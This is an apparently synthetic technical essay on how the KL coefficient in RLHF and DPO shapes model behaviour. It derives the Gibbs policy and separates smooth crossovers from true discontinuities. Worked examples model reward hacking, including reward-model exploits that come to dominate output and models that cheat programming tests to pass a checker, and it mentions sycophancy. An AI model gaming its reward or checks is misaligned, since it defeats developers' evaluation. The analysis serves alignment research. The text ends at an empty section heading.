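# Does Model Behaviour Jump When the KL Coefficient Changes? Theory, Sweeps and Safe Settings in Preference Optimization

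## The KL coefficient and what counts as an abrupt change

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, because qualities such as helpfulness and tact are hard to write down as a formula but fairly easy to recognise in a side-by-side comparison. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first release of ChatGPT. Most versions contain a number, the KL coefficient β, that controls how far training moves the model from where it started. A small change in β might shift the model's behaviour slightly, or it might make the behaviour jump.

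### From comparisons to an objective

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of instructions and good answers, and keep a frozen copy of the result, called the reference model. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model to produce high-scoring answers. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third.

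The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a judge prefers the first of two answers with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the scores are equal, the judge picks each answer 50% of the time. With a gap of 1, the judge picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged.

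So the reward is a proxy, fitted to a finite set of comparisons, and it can be badly wrong about answers unlike the ones people compared. If developers train hard against it with no restraint, the model can drift into text that scores well and reads terribly. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden changes of language and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer. Hence the penalty. The training objective is to maximize

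E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model. The first term, E[r], is the average reward of the answers that π produces. The second term is the KL distance between π and π₀, multiplied by β, so β is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of distance. If β is 0.1, a change in behaviour that adds 5 units of distance improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.5.

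The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards and on the reference model. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines which β makes 90% of outputs valid at the exact optimum when the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. That β is 0.45 if the reference model already gives valid answers half the time, and 0.23 if it does so one time in ten.

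### Distance in nats

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Then average the logarithms, weighting each by the new probability:

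0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, as a bit is for logarithms to base 2. If the reference model had given A a probability of only 0.01, reaching the same 0.9 would take a KL divergence of 3.82 nats, about ten times as much, because A started out much rarer. The trained model would behave identically in both cases.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not strictly a distance. Swapping them in the first example changes the result from 0.368 to 0.511 nats. Practitioners still call it a distance, and the following sections keep that usage.

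Summing over all possible answers is infeasible for real text, so the training code samples answers from the current model and averages the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. This difference adds up across tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats over a 300-token answer.

### How training applies the pressure

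Most of the experiments train a model toward higher reward in one of a few ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The recurring algorithms are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO trains an extra network to predict the reward and reinforces whatever exceeds the prediction. GRPO replaces that network's prediction with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. PPO code traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while standard GRPO adds it directly to the loss.

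Both algorithms also clip their updates, which limits how much a single batch of answers can change the model. Unlike the KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves from its starting point, clipping limits only how far it moves from its most recent version, so many small updates over a long run can still add up to a large change.

β can also change during a run. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 10* that the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL distance and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2% per update to reach it. Practitioners later settled on a small constant β. Several 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty, which is equivalent to setting β = 0.

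Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The value of n controls the KL distance from the original model, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. PPO typically reaches much larger KL distances.

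Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. As Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, shows step by step, the exact optimum of the penalized objective (the Gibbs policy) lets one write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and the result is a loss that needs only pairs of answers:

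−log σ(βΔ)

The DPO margin Δ is how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, in log-probability, than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so it favours the rejected answer by 2. After some training, the log-probabilities are −41 and −44, so the model favours the preferred answer by 3. Then Δ = 5, and with β = 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. The loss fell even though both answers became less likely, because it depends only on the margin. In this loss β also affects the size of each update, which is one reason intuitions from reinforcement learning may not carry over.

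### Which way β points

Papers use β in opposite ways. With the objective above, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference at the exact optimum. But Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, multiply the KL term by β⁻¹, so a larger β moves the model further from the reference. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses β in the same way, inside a factor exp(βr). The difference is only in notation, and replacing β with 1/β removes it.

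*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026), the study that makes the strongest claim of abrupt change, is easier to misread. Pollanen uses the standard DPO loss, with β in its usual place, but calls a larger β "higher alignment pressure" because β scales the preference term in the loss. That description could suggest that a larger β corresponds to a model further from the reference. β does scale the preference term, but by the derivation of DPO a larger β corresponds to a model closer to the reference. A short training run may or may not behave as the derivation predicts.

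From here on, β is the weight on the KL penalty, and λ = 1/β, the inverse temperature, measures how strongly reward reshapes the reference distribution. We convert results from papers that use the opposite convention to this notation.

### Three shapes on a plot

A sweep is a set of models trained identically except for the KL coefficient, β. To look for an abrupt change, we can plot a behaviour against β, such as the share of answers that agree with a user's false claim, with one point for each model.

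An apparent jump might be a *crossover*, where the curve is nearly flat, then steep over a narrow range of β, then nearly flat again. This looks like a jump on a plot with few values of β, but if more models are trained within the steep range, their results fall between the existing points and show a continuous slope. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward training can produce "seemingly sudden behavioral changes" when β passes a threshold. "Seemingly" is accurate because the formula behind this remark is continuous in β.

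A *discontinuity* is a jump that remains however finely one samples β. The curve approaches one level from the left and a different level from the right, and new points near the break land on one level or the other. No finite sweep can prove that a change is discontinuous, but a sweep can put an upper limit on the change's width, for example by showing that it happens between β = 0.0080 and β = 0.0081.

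*Hysteresis* produces two curves when behaviour is plotted against β. If β is lowered in stages while training continues, the behaviour changes at one value, and if β is then raised, it changes back at a different value. Between those values, the model's behaviour depends on whether β was lowered or raised to get there. *Experimental observation of multimode quantum phase transitions in a superconducting Bose-Hubbard simulator* (2025) reports this pattern in a circuit that stays in its initial phase over a range of pump frequencies and then switches sharply. The loop appears only when the experimenters sweep the frequency faster than the circuit switches phases by itself. Similarly, a language model that has not finished adapting to a new β will still show effects of the old one. This counts as hysteresis by the definition here, but it is not evidence of a discontinuity.

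Pollanen's working definition of a "phase transition" combines a qualitative change over a narrow interval of β, path dependence, and results that vary strongly with the random seed. These are reasonable things to worry about, but a steep crossover in a noisy, unfinished training process could meet all three criteria. The label alone therefore does not show whether the curve has a true jump or a steep but continuous change.

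The choice of score can also make a smooth change in the model look abrupt. Zhao gives the example of a model whose probability for the correct option rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test item. Accuracy can stay at zero throughout, because some wrong option remains slightly more likely. A small further rise in the correct option's probability then makes accuracy jump.

### Across β, or along a single run

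Sudden changes during training are well documented, but they are a different phenomenon. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, performs poorly on new ones for a long time, and then improves on them fairly quickly. Something similar happens in fine-tuning. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites work by Turner and colleagues in which models learn directions for misaligned behaviour within a narrow window of training steps. These cases show that a model can change abruptly as training proceeds, but they don't show whether two models trained with slightly different β end up far apart.

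An abrupt change over training steps can look like an abrupt change across β. Suppose every run in a sweep undergoes the same sudden change, but later when β is larger, and the experimenter stops every run at step 200. Only the runs with a small β will have changed by then, so the plot against β will show a jump that would disappear if all the runs had trained for long enough.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) separates the effect of β from that of training time by tracking behaviour over 400 steps at each of three values of β, from 0.0025 to 0.01. The experiment raised the reward for two formatting features and compared the results with placebo runs, for 18 runs in all. Formatting rose at first at almost the same speed whatever the value of β, so a sweep stopped after 30 steps would have shown little effect of β. The runs differed later, in the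 level at which formatting flattened out. Even there, β mattered less than theory predicts. At the exact optimum, a fourfold increase in β should cut the effect to a quarter, but the fitted trend implies a cut to roughly half.

### What hangs on the answer

Developers rarely test many settings. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tries three values of β, finds the middle one best and recommends a moderate value. *AGPO* (2026), on training for mathematical reasoning, also tries three (0, 0.0005 and 0.001) and gets accuracies of 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% on the MATH benchmark. Testing so few values is sensible if behaviour varies smoothly and not too steeply, because three similar results are then decent evidence about the values in between. If behaviour can jump, the results are evidence only about the values tested.

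Pollanen's main sweep shows what the bad case might look like. On a small set of logic questions, Mistral-7B's average probe margin (the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, adjusted for length) was +0.16 at β = 0.008, −0.06 at 0.009 and +0.04 at 0.010. A developer who tested only β = 0.008 would have concluded that the model favours correct answers, but at 0.009 the average margin slightly favours wrong ones. These margins are small and come from a handful of questions, so the differences might be noise.

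Behaviour can change abruptly even when β is fixed, if the current setting is close to a threshold. Only the ratio of reward to β matters at the optimum, so a new reward model whose scores are 10% higher has the same effect as lowering β by about 9%.

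## What the exact optimum predicts: smooth curves that can be very steep

The penalized objective has an exact solution, which shows where such thresholds lie and how sharp they are. It assumes that the model can adopt any distribution over answers and that training reaches the optimum. Under these assumptions, behaviour never jumps as β changes, but a behaviour can go from almost never occurring to almost always occurring over a range of β narrower than the gap between neighbouring settings in a typical sweep.

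### Deriving the Gibbs policy

Fix one prompt, and give each possible answer y a reward r(y) and a reference probability π₀(y) above zero. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length has finitely many possible answers, though the number is astronomical. The objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. To enforce that constraint, add a term η(Σ π(y) − 1), where η is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

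r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β + η = 0

The last two terms are the same for every answer, so ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] equals r(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating both sides, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the Gibbs policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose two answers each start with a probability of 50% and one scores 1 point higher. The better answer's probability is then 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and 99.995% at β = 0.1.

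This solution is the only maximum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that the objective equals β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and the KL distance is zero only when π equals π*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the objective's strict concavity. An optimum can jump when there are two separate peaks and the lower one becomes the higher. This objective has only one peak, so its optimum changes continuously with β.

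Dividing the probabilities of two answers a and b cancels Z and leaves a simpler formula:

ln[π*(a)/π*(b)] = ln[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + λ[r(a) − r(b)]

The log-odds between any two answers are therefore linear in λ = 1/β, with the reference model's log-odds as the intercept and the reward gap as the slope. Any change that looks abrupt in a plot of probabilities comes from converting these log-odds into probabilities.

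### Reward as energy, β as temperature

Physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution, in which a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) equate energy with negative reward, temperature with β, and the partition function with Z, the sum that normalizes the probabilities. A hot system spreads over all its states, and cooling concentrates it in those with the lowest energy. Likewise, a model with a large β keeps the variety of its reference distribution, and lowering β concentrates it on the highest-scoring answers.

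The objective corresponds to free energy, E − TS, where S is entropy. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, by Li and Liu, replaces E with negative reward and the entropy term with the KL penalty. In physics, β usually denotes the inverse temperature, and Li and Liu use it that way in one sentence, although β is the temperature in their formulas. They do not assume that training reaches equilibrium or that every jump in performance is a phase transition.

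In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) interpret the Gibbs policy as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior belief about which answer is right, and exp(r/β) is the strength of new evidence for each answer. An answer that starts out a million times less likely than its rival needs ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8 nats of evidence to become equally likely, and a reward advantage of 2 supplies 2/β nats.

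### Reward variance sets the slope

The partition function is Z(λ) = Σ π₀(y) exp(λr(y)). With finitely many answers and bounded rewards, Z is a finite sum of exponentials and is always positive. Its logarithm therefore has derivatives of every order at every finite λ, and so does the probability of every answer. This rules out a discontinuity at any β above zero. A discontinuity would require something the ideal case leaves out, such as a limit of infinitely many answers or a model that can represent only some distributions.

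The derivatives themselves are informative. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives three of them. Differentiating ln Z once gives the average reward under the Gibbs policy:

d ln Z/dλ = Σ π₀(y) r(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z = E[r]

Differentiating again gives the variance of the reward:

dE[r]/dλ = E[r²] − E[r]² = Var(r)

For the KL distance, take the logarithm of π*(y)/π₀(y), which is λr(y) − ln Z, and average it. This gives KL = λE[r] − ln Z. Its derivative is E[r] + λVar(r) − E[r], so

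dKL/dλ = λVar(r)

A variance is never negative, so lowering β cannot reduce the average reward or the KL distance at the exact optimum. If the rewards span a range R, the variance is also at most R²/4, which limits how fast the average reward can rise with λ.

A similar rule holds for any measured behaviour g. Shapira and colleagues prove that its total shift from the reference model to the Gibbs policy equals the covariance of g with exp(λr) under the reference model, divided by Z. For a small step in λ, the slope is dE[g]/dλ = Cov(g, r), with the covariance taken under the current Gibbs policy. If g is a yes-or-no property found in a share s of outputs, this slope equals s(1 − s) times the reward gap between outputs with the property and outputs without it.

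Reward variance peaks where behaviour changes fastest because reweighting outputs by reward has almost no effect when nearly all of them earn the same reward. The effect is largest when the outputs are split evenly between low and high scores, which is also when the variance is largest. When behaviour is plotted against β instead of 1/β, every slope changes sign and is multiplied by 1/β². The same change in β therefore has a much larger effect at 0.1 than at 1, as long as the rewards still vary.

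In physics, Var(E)/T² is the heat capacity, up to a constant. A system with only two energy levels shows a clear peak in heat capacity as it warms, known as the Schottky anomaly, even though it has no phase transition. A peak in reward variance likewise indicates rapid change, but it is not evidence of a discontinuity.

### A one-in-a-million exploit

Suppose a reward model has a flaw, and answers that exploit it score 2 points more than ordinary answers. The reference model produces such an answer with probability p = 10⁻⁶. Treating all exploiting answers as a single option is legitimate if they share one score, because, as Song and Zhu show, the optimum then keeps the proportions within the group and only changes the group's total. The log-odds of the exploit are

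ln[p/(1 − p)] + 2/β

and they reach zero, meaning half of all outputs, at β = 2/ln(10⁶) ≈ 0.145.

| β | Share of outputs that exploit the flaw | Reward variance | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 0.172 | 10% | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| 0.145 | 49% | 1.00 | 6.14 |
| 0.125 | 90% | 0.36 | 12.09 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.008 | 13.77 |

Between β = 1 and β = 0.1, the rows show a steep but smooth crossover in the exploit's share of outputs. Near the midpoint, lowering β by 0.01 adds about 24 percentage points to that share. Because the slope with respect to β includes a factor of 1/β², the curve is steepest slightly below the midpoint, at about β = 0.142. A developer who tests only the two endpoints would see the share rise from 0.0007% to 99.8% and could reasonably mistake the crossover for a phase transition.

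The general formula for the crossing point is

β = (reward advantage) / ln[(1 − p)/p]

so the reward advantage and the rarity together decide where the crossing happens. The relative width of the crossover depends on rarity alone. Define the width as the distance between the values of β that give 10% and 90%, divided by the value that gives 50%. It is 124% for p = 10⁻², 33% for p = 10⁻⁶, 16% for p = 10⁻¹² and 1.9% for p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, whatever the reward advantage. The last case is less exotic than it looks, since one particular answer of a few hundred tokens can easily be that improbable.

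On an axis of λ, rarity hardly affects the width of the transition. With a reward advantage of 2, the exploit always goes from 10% to 90% as λ rises by 2.2. A rarer exploit only starts this rise at a larger λ, where 2.2 is a smaller fraction of λ. Whether rare behaviours switch more sharply therefore depends partly on the axis. They do on a logarithmic scale, which matters in practice because developers usually vary β by factors.

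GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, tested the crossing formula in a small simulation. One group of good answers had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives a crossing at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation the preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The switch was mild because the higher-scoring answers were less than seven times rarer than the others under the reference. By the log-odds formula, they go from 0.8 to 1.8 times as likely as the others over that range.

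The changes that Li and Liu describe seem sudden because a rare behaviour stays too rare to notice until its reward advantage offsets its low starting probability. The reference model could already produce the behaviour, so the model has learned nothing new. But a developer is unlikely to find a one-in-a-million exploit beforehand, because 10,000 samples from the reference model would have only a 1% chance of including it.

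The formula holds even when the reward is wrong. *GARDO* (2025), a study of reward hacking in image generators, points out that when the proxy reward ranks a worse sample above a better one, the optimum favours the worse sample by the same exponential factor.

Actual training could miss this crossover, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model samples. If a run samples 100,000 answers while the exploit is still as rare as it was at the start, it has about a 10% chance of sampling the exploit at all. At β = 0.1, the exploit might come to dominate some runs and never appear in others, so the results would differ widely between random seeds, even though the exact optimum does not depend on the seed.

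A crossover can also happen while β stays fixed. Some developers train in rounds and replace the reference model with the latest model after each one. Each round then multiplies the odds by another factor of exp(r/β), so at the exact optimum m rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/m, as Song and Zhu derive. At β = 1, the exploit above would account for 2% of outputs after five rounds, 14% after six, 55% after seven and 90% after eight.

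### When scores vary within a behaviour

So far, we have assumed that every answer of a given kind has the same score. Real reward-model scores are spread out, and Faria and Smith report that the scores of a base model's answers to a prompt follow a mixture of normal distributions. A mixture behaves differently because each group's spread matters as well as its average.

Reweighting a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ by exp(λr) leaves its width unchanged and moves its mean to μ + λσ². The group's total weight is multiplied by exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2). For two groups with weights w₁ and w₂, the log-odds of group 2 against group 1 are

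ln(w₂/w₁) + λ(μ₂ − μ₁) + λ²(σ₂² − σ₁²)/2

The λ² term eventually outgrows the others, so the group with the wider spread of scores dominates at a small enough β, even if its average score is lower.

Suppose ordinary answers have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while a group of odd answers, making up 0.1% of the reference model's output, has scores with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. As β falls from a very large value, the odd answers first become rarer, reaching a minimum of 0.085% at β = 3. They return to 0.1% at β = 1.5, then climb to 10% at β = 0.47, 50% at 0.40 and 90% at 0.35. The relative width of this crossover is 28%, compared with 71% for an equally rare behaviour with a fixed score. A developer who lowered β from 10 to 3 and expected the decline in odd answers to continue down to 0.35 would be wrong.

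This curve is also smooth. Its weakness is that it depends on the tail of the distribution. At the crossing, the typical odd answer has a score of 9, five standard deviations above the group's original mean, and only about one odd answer in 3.5 million scores that high under the reference model. Actual scores have a maximum and may not follow a normal curve that far out.

Best-of-n sampling reacts quite differently to such a group. Under assumptions they call strong, Faria and Smith derive the β at which the Gibbs policy resembles best-of-n. It depends on n and the standard deviation of the dominant group; when that standard deviation is 1, β ≈ 0.62 for n = 16 and β ≈ 0.32 for n = 1,000. But at β = 0.32 the Gibbs policy in the example draws 99% of its output from the odd group, whereas the best of 1,000 samples comes from that group only about 2% of the time, because on average only one of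 the 1,000 belongs to it. The equivalence therefore does not hold for the rare behaviours that cause the steepest crossovers.

### Answers with equal rewards

In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic checker that gives 1 to any accepted answer and 0 to the rest. Two accepted answers have the same reward, so the term containing λ vanishes from their log-odds, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at every β.

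*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* works through a case with five answers, with reference probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The checker accepts the first three. Their combined probability is 50% in the reference model, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.2. As β approaches zero, their individual probabilities approach 20%, 44% and 36%, which is the reference distribution with the rejected answers removed. At β = 0 exactly, every distribution that contains only accepted answers scores equally well on the objective, including one that always gives the same answer.

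GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of variety seen after reinforcement learning follows from the objective itself and would occur even with perfect optimization. If a checker accepts both a common solution and a rare one, lowering β cannot bring the rare one's probability closer to the common one's. If their rewards differ even slightly, a small β is worse still for diversity. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward solution by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

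*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same Gibbs policy but concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer keeps a probability above zero. This appears to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, but both derivations are correct. An answer with probability 10⁻⁴³ will practically never be sampled, so GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion is more convincing when β is small and rewards are unequal.

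For exact ties, their case is weaker. The optimum keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among equally rewarded answers. In their own experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with equal reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The exact optimum would keep the base model's ratio in every run, so the training process must be partly responsible for the near-total collapse and for the runs that settled on 2.

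Their remedy uses the crossing formula in reverse. Among answers that are good enough, they raise the reward of each rarer one by β times the difference between its log-probability and that of a common good answer. With β = 0.1, an answer 1,000 times rarer gets a bonus of 0.69, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 in nearly equal numbers.

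Ties also matter for exploits. Suppose a reference model solves a programming task honestly 9% of the time, cheats in a way that passes the tests 1% of the time, and fails otherwise. At β = 0.2, 94% of outputs pass the tests, and cheating has risen from 1% to 9.4% of all outputs. Cheating still accounts for one in ten accepted answers, as it did in the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) state in *Wrong the Same Way* the general result that, at the optimum, the share of exploits among accepted answers equals the reference model's share for every β above zero. A developer therefore cannot remove such an exploit by adjusting β, and has to repair the checker or change the reference model. In trained networks, learning on one prompt also affects behaviour on others, and Li and colleagues find that this can raise or lower the share.

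The protection lasts only while the rewards are exactly tied. If the cheating answers earn 0.01 more, perhaps through a small bonus for brevity, their ratio to honest answers goes from 1:9 in the reference model to about 1:3 at β = 0.01 and about 2,400:1 at β = 0.001. The two are equally likely at β = 0.0046, which is inside the range that developers use.

### How closely one trained model follows the formula

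Song and Zhu compared the Gibbs policy with the measured behaviour of Qwen3.5-9B. In one task the model chose the next safety test to run from seven options, and in another it chose the next step of a physics problem from four. Each option had a fixed reward that the model could not see. Training ran for eight rounds, with the reference model replaced after each. Song and Zhu used the Gibbs formula to predict the change in each choice's probability from the initial probabilities and one fitted scale factor per task. The predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics steps.

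The scale factor measures how far the training fell short of the optimum. It was 3.04 for the safety tests and 3.45 for the physics steps, so the model behaved as if β were about three times its nominal value. Song and Zhu then repeated the safety-test training with seven other KL coefficients. The factor was close to 1 when the coefficient was 1.5 or more and departed from 1 at smaller values, which they attributed to unfinished training. Rescaling each run by its own factor brought all eight close to a single curve.

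This is good evidence that a trained model can move along the predicted path, and that it may lag behind when β is small. It provides little evidence about the steep crossovers above. The model chose from a short list of options in its prompt, so none was nearly as rare as one in a million.

### Averaging over prompts

The formulas so far describe a single prompt. A benchmark averages over hundreds of prompts, and each can have a different reward gap and different reference probabilities, so each can have a different crossing point.

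Suppose an exploit has a reward advantage of 2 on each of five prompts, with reference probabilities of 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰. The exploit reaches 50% probability at β = 0.44, 0.22, 0.145, 0.109 and 0.087 respectively. On the middle prompt, it goes from 10% to 90% while β falls by a factor of 1.4. The average over all five prompts makes the same rise while β falls by a factor of 5, from 0.44 to 0.087. With five prompts the average rises in visible steps, but with several hundred the steps blend into a gentle slope. Song and Zhu find the same effect when they average over starting points with different reward gaps. They approximate the exact result, a sum of several exponentials, by a single curve with one effective gap.

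A benchmark average can therefore change gradually with β even when behaviour on every prompt changes steeply. At β = 0.12, the exploit in this example appears in 62% of answers on average, but in over 90% of answers to three of the prompts and under 20% of answers to the other two.

Averaging over prompts smooths the benchmark curve only if the crossing points differ. If the reward model overrated the same opening phrase on every prompt, and the reference model gave that phrase about the same low probability each time, the crossing points would be close together. The benchmark curve would then be nearly as steep as the curve for a single prompt. A steep benchmark curve therefore suggests that the change in behaviour has the same cause on many prompts.

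The variance identity carries over to averages across prompts, where the slope of the average reward is the average of the variances *within* each prompt. Pooling all the rewards and taking one variance would also include the variation between easy and hard prompts, which doesn't affect how fast the model responds to β.

Pooling can also create a trend that is absent from the individual prompts. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of the reference model's answers to an easy prompt and 10% of its answers to a hard one. All the accepted answers to the easy prompt are honest, but half of those to the hard prompt are exploits. Pooled over both prompts, exploits are 5% of accepted answers. As β approaches zero, the checker accepts nearly every answer to both prompts, and the pooled figure rises to 25%, even though the shares on the two prompts stay at 0% and 50%. Li and colleagues calculate that this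 effect alone would raise the pooled exploit share in their test environment by 5.7 percentage points.

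## Where a true discontinuity could come from

The proof that behaviour varies smoothly with β assumes a finite set of answers, bounded rewards, a model that can adopt any distribution, and training that reaches the optimum. If one of these assumptions fails, a true jump becomes possible in theory. Very long answers can approximate an infinite set, and an unbounded reward can leave the objective without an optimum. A real network can represent only some distributions, and training may get stuck before it reaches the best of them. These network limitations matter most in practice because they don't depend on infinitely many answers or unbounded rewards.

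### Longer answers, sharper crossovers

Suppose an exploit has to run through a whole answer of n tokens, and each token makes it rarer under the reference model by the same factor. Its reference probability is then e^(−sn), where s is the cost in nats per token. Suppose also that its reward advantage grows with length, as δn. Under the Gibbs policy, the log-odds of the exploit are approximately

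n(λδ − s)

The exploit's log-odds reach zero at λ = s/δ whatever the length, but their slope is proportional to n, so the exploit's share goes from 10% to 90% as λ rises by 4.4/(δn). With s = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the crossing is always at β = 0.2. The range of β over which the share goes from 10% to 90% is 46% of that value for 100 tokens, 4.4% for 1,000 and 0.44% for 10,000. The curve is smooth at every finite length, but in the limit of infinite length the share jumps from 0 to 100% as β falls below 0.2. Physicists call this a first-order transition, in which a quantity such as the average reward per token jumps from one level to another.

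The assumption that reward grows in proportion to length is doubtful for language models, because a reward model usually gives one score to the whole answer. If the exploit's advantage is fixed at 2, the crossing moves from β = 0.2 at 100 tokens to 0.02 at 1,000 and 0.002 at 10,000. The crossover still becomes narrower relative to β, but at any given β an exploit disappears if it is long enough.

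A true discontinuity also requires an exploit that works only when all its tokens appear together. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that picks each token independently and a reward that adds up over tokens. It proves that the optimal model also picks each token independently, from a reweighted token distribution. The average reward per token therefore depends on λ in the same way for 10 tokens as for 10,000, so length alone does not make the change in reward sharper.

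Even in this model, a yes-or-no measurement can change sharply. Suppose filler words become more likely under the optimal policy as β falls. In a 400-token answer, the probability that most of the tokens are filler goes from 10% to 90% over a range of λ about 17 times narrower than the range over which the proportion of filler goes from 10% to 90%. A developer who labels answers "mostly filler" or "mostly content" would therefore see a much more abrupt change than one who counts the filler words.

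Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, let each token depend on a limited stretch of earlier text and treat the reward as a sum of terms that each depend on neighbouring positions. They multiply each transition probability P by exp(λr), where r is the reward for that transition. As answers get longer, ln Z per token approaches the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. If there are finitely many contexts and the model can get from any of them to any other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem ensures that no other eigenvalue equals the largest one. The largest eigenvalue is therefore a smooth function of λ, and there is no discontinuity even at infinite length. For the same reason, a one-dimensional chain of magnets with short-range forces has no phase transition.

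The crossover can still be very narrow. Suppose ordinary text enters a repetitive loop with probability 10⁻⁶ per token, the loop continues with probability 0.9 per token, and each token that continues it earns a reward of 0.02. In a very long answer, the loop takes up half the text at β ≈ 0.19, and the crossover's relative width is 1.6%. Lengthening the answer beyond a few thousand tokens doesn't make the change any sharper, because the loop starts and stops many times within one answer.

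These proofs do not rule out a jump caused by an exploit that needs a whole answer, because a language model can usually see everything it has written so far and a reward model scores the answer as a whole. That jump still depends on holding β fixed. Balasundaram and Rameshwar instead set a budget for the KL distance. In the 1,000-token example above, a model that always uses the exploit has a KL distance of 100 nats, so a budget of 30 nats allows the exploit in about 30% of answers. Raising the budget raises that share gradually. A controller that holds the KL distance fixed would therefore avoid the jump in this case.

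Both sides of the trade-off do grow with size in an example from the statistical mechanics of learning. *Statistical Mechanics of Learning from Examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) analyses a perceptron, a one-layer classifier, whose N weights are each +1 or −1. It learns from examples labelled by another perceptron of the same kind. The weights follow a Gibbs distribution, with training error in place of negative reward and temperature T in place of β. With α examples per weight, the total training error grows with N, and so does the logarithm of the number of weight settings at a given level of accuracy.

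At high temperature, only α/T matters. In the limit of large N, the error on new examples falls from about 30% to zero at α/T ≈ 1.70. A perceptron in the high-error state can stay there until α/T ≈ 2.08, so the theory also predicts hysteresis. Lowering T with α fixed crosses the same threshold. T corresponds closely to β because both multiply the same kind of entropy term, but the Gibbs distribution here is over weight settings, whereas in preference optimization it is over answers.

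### Freezing without a jump

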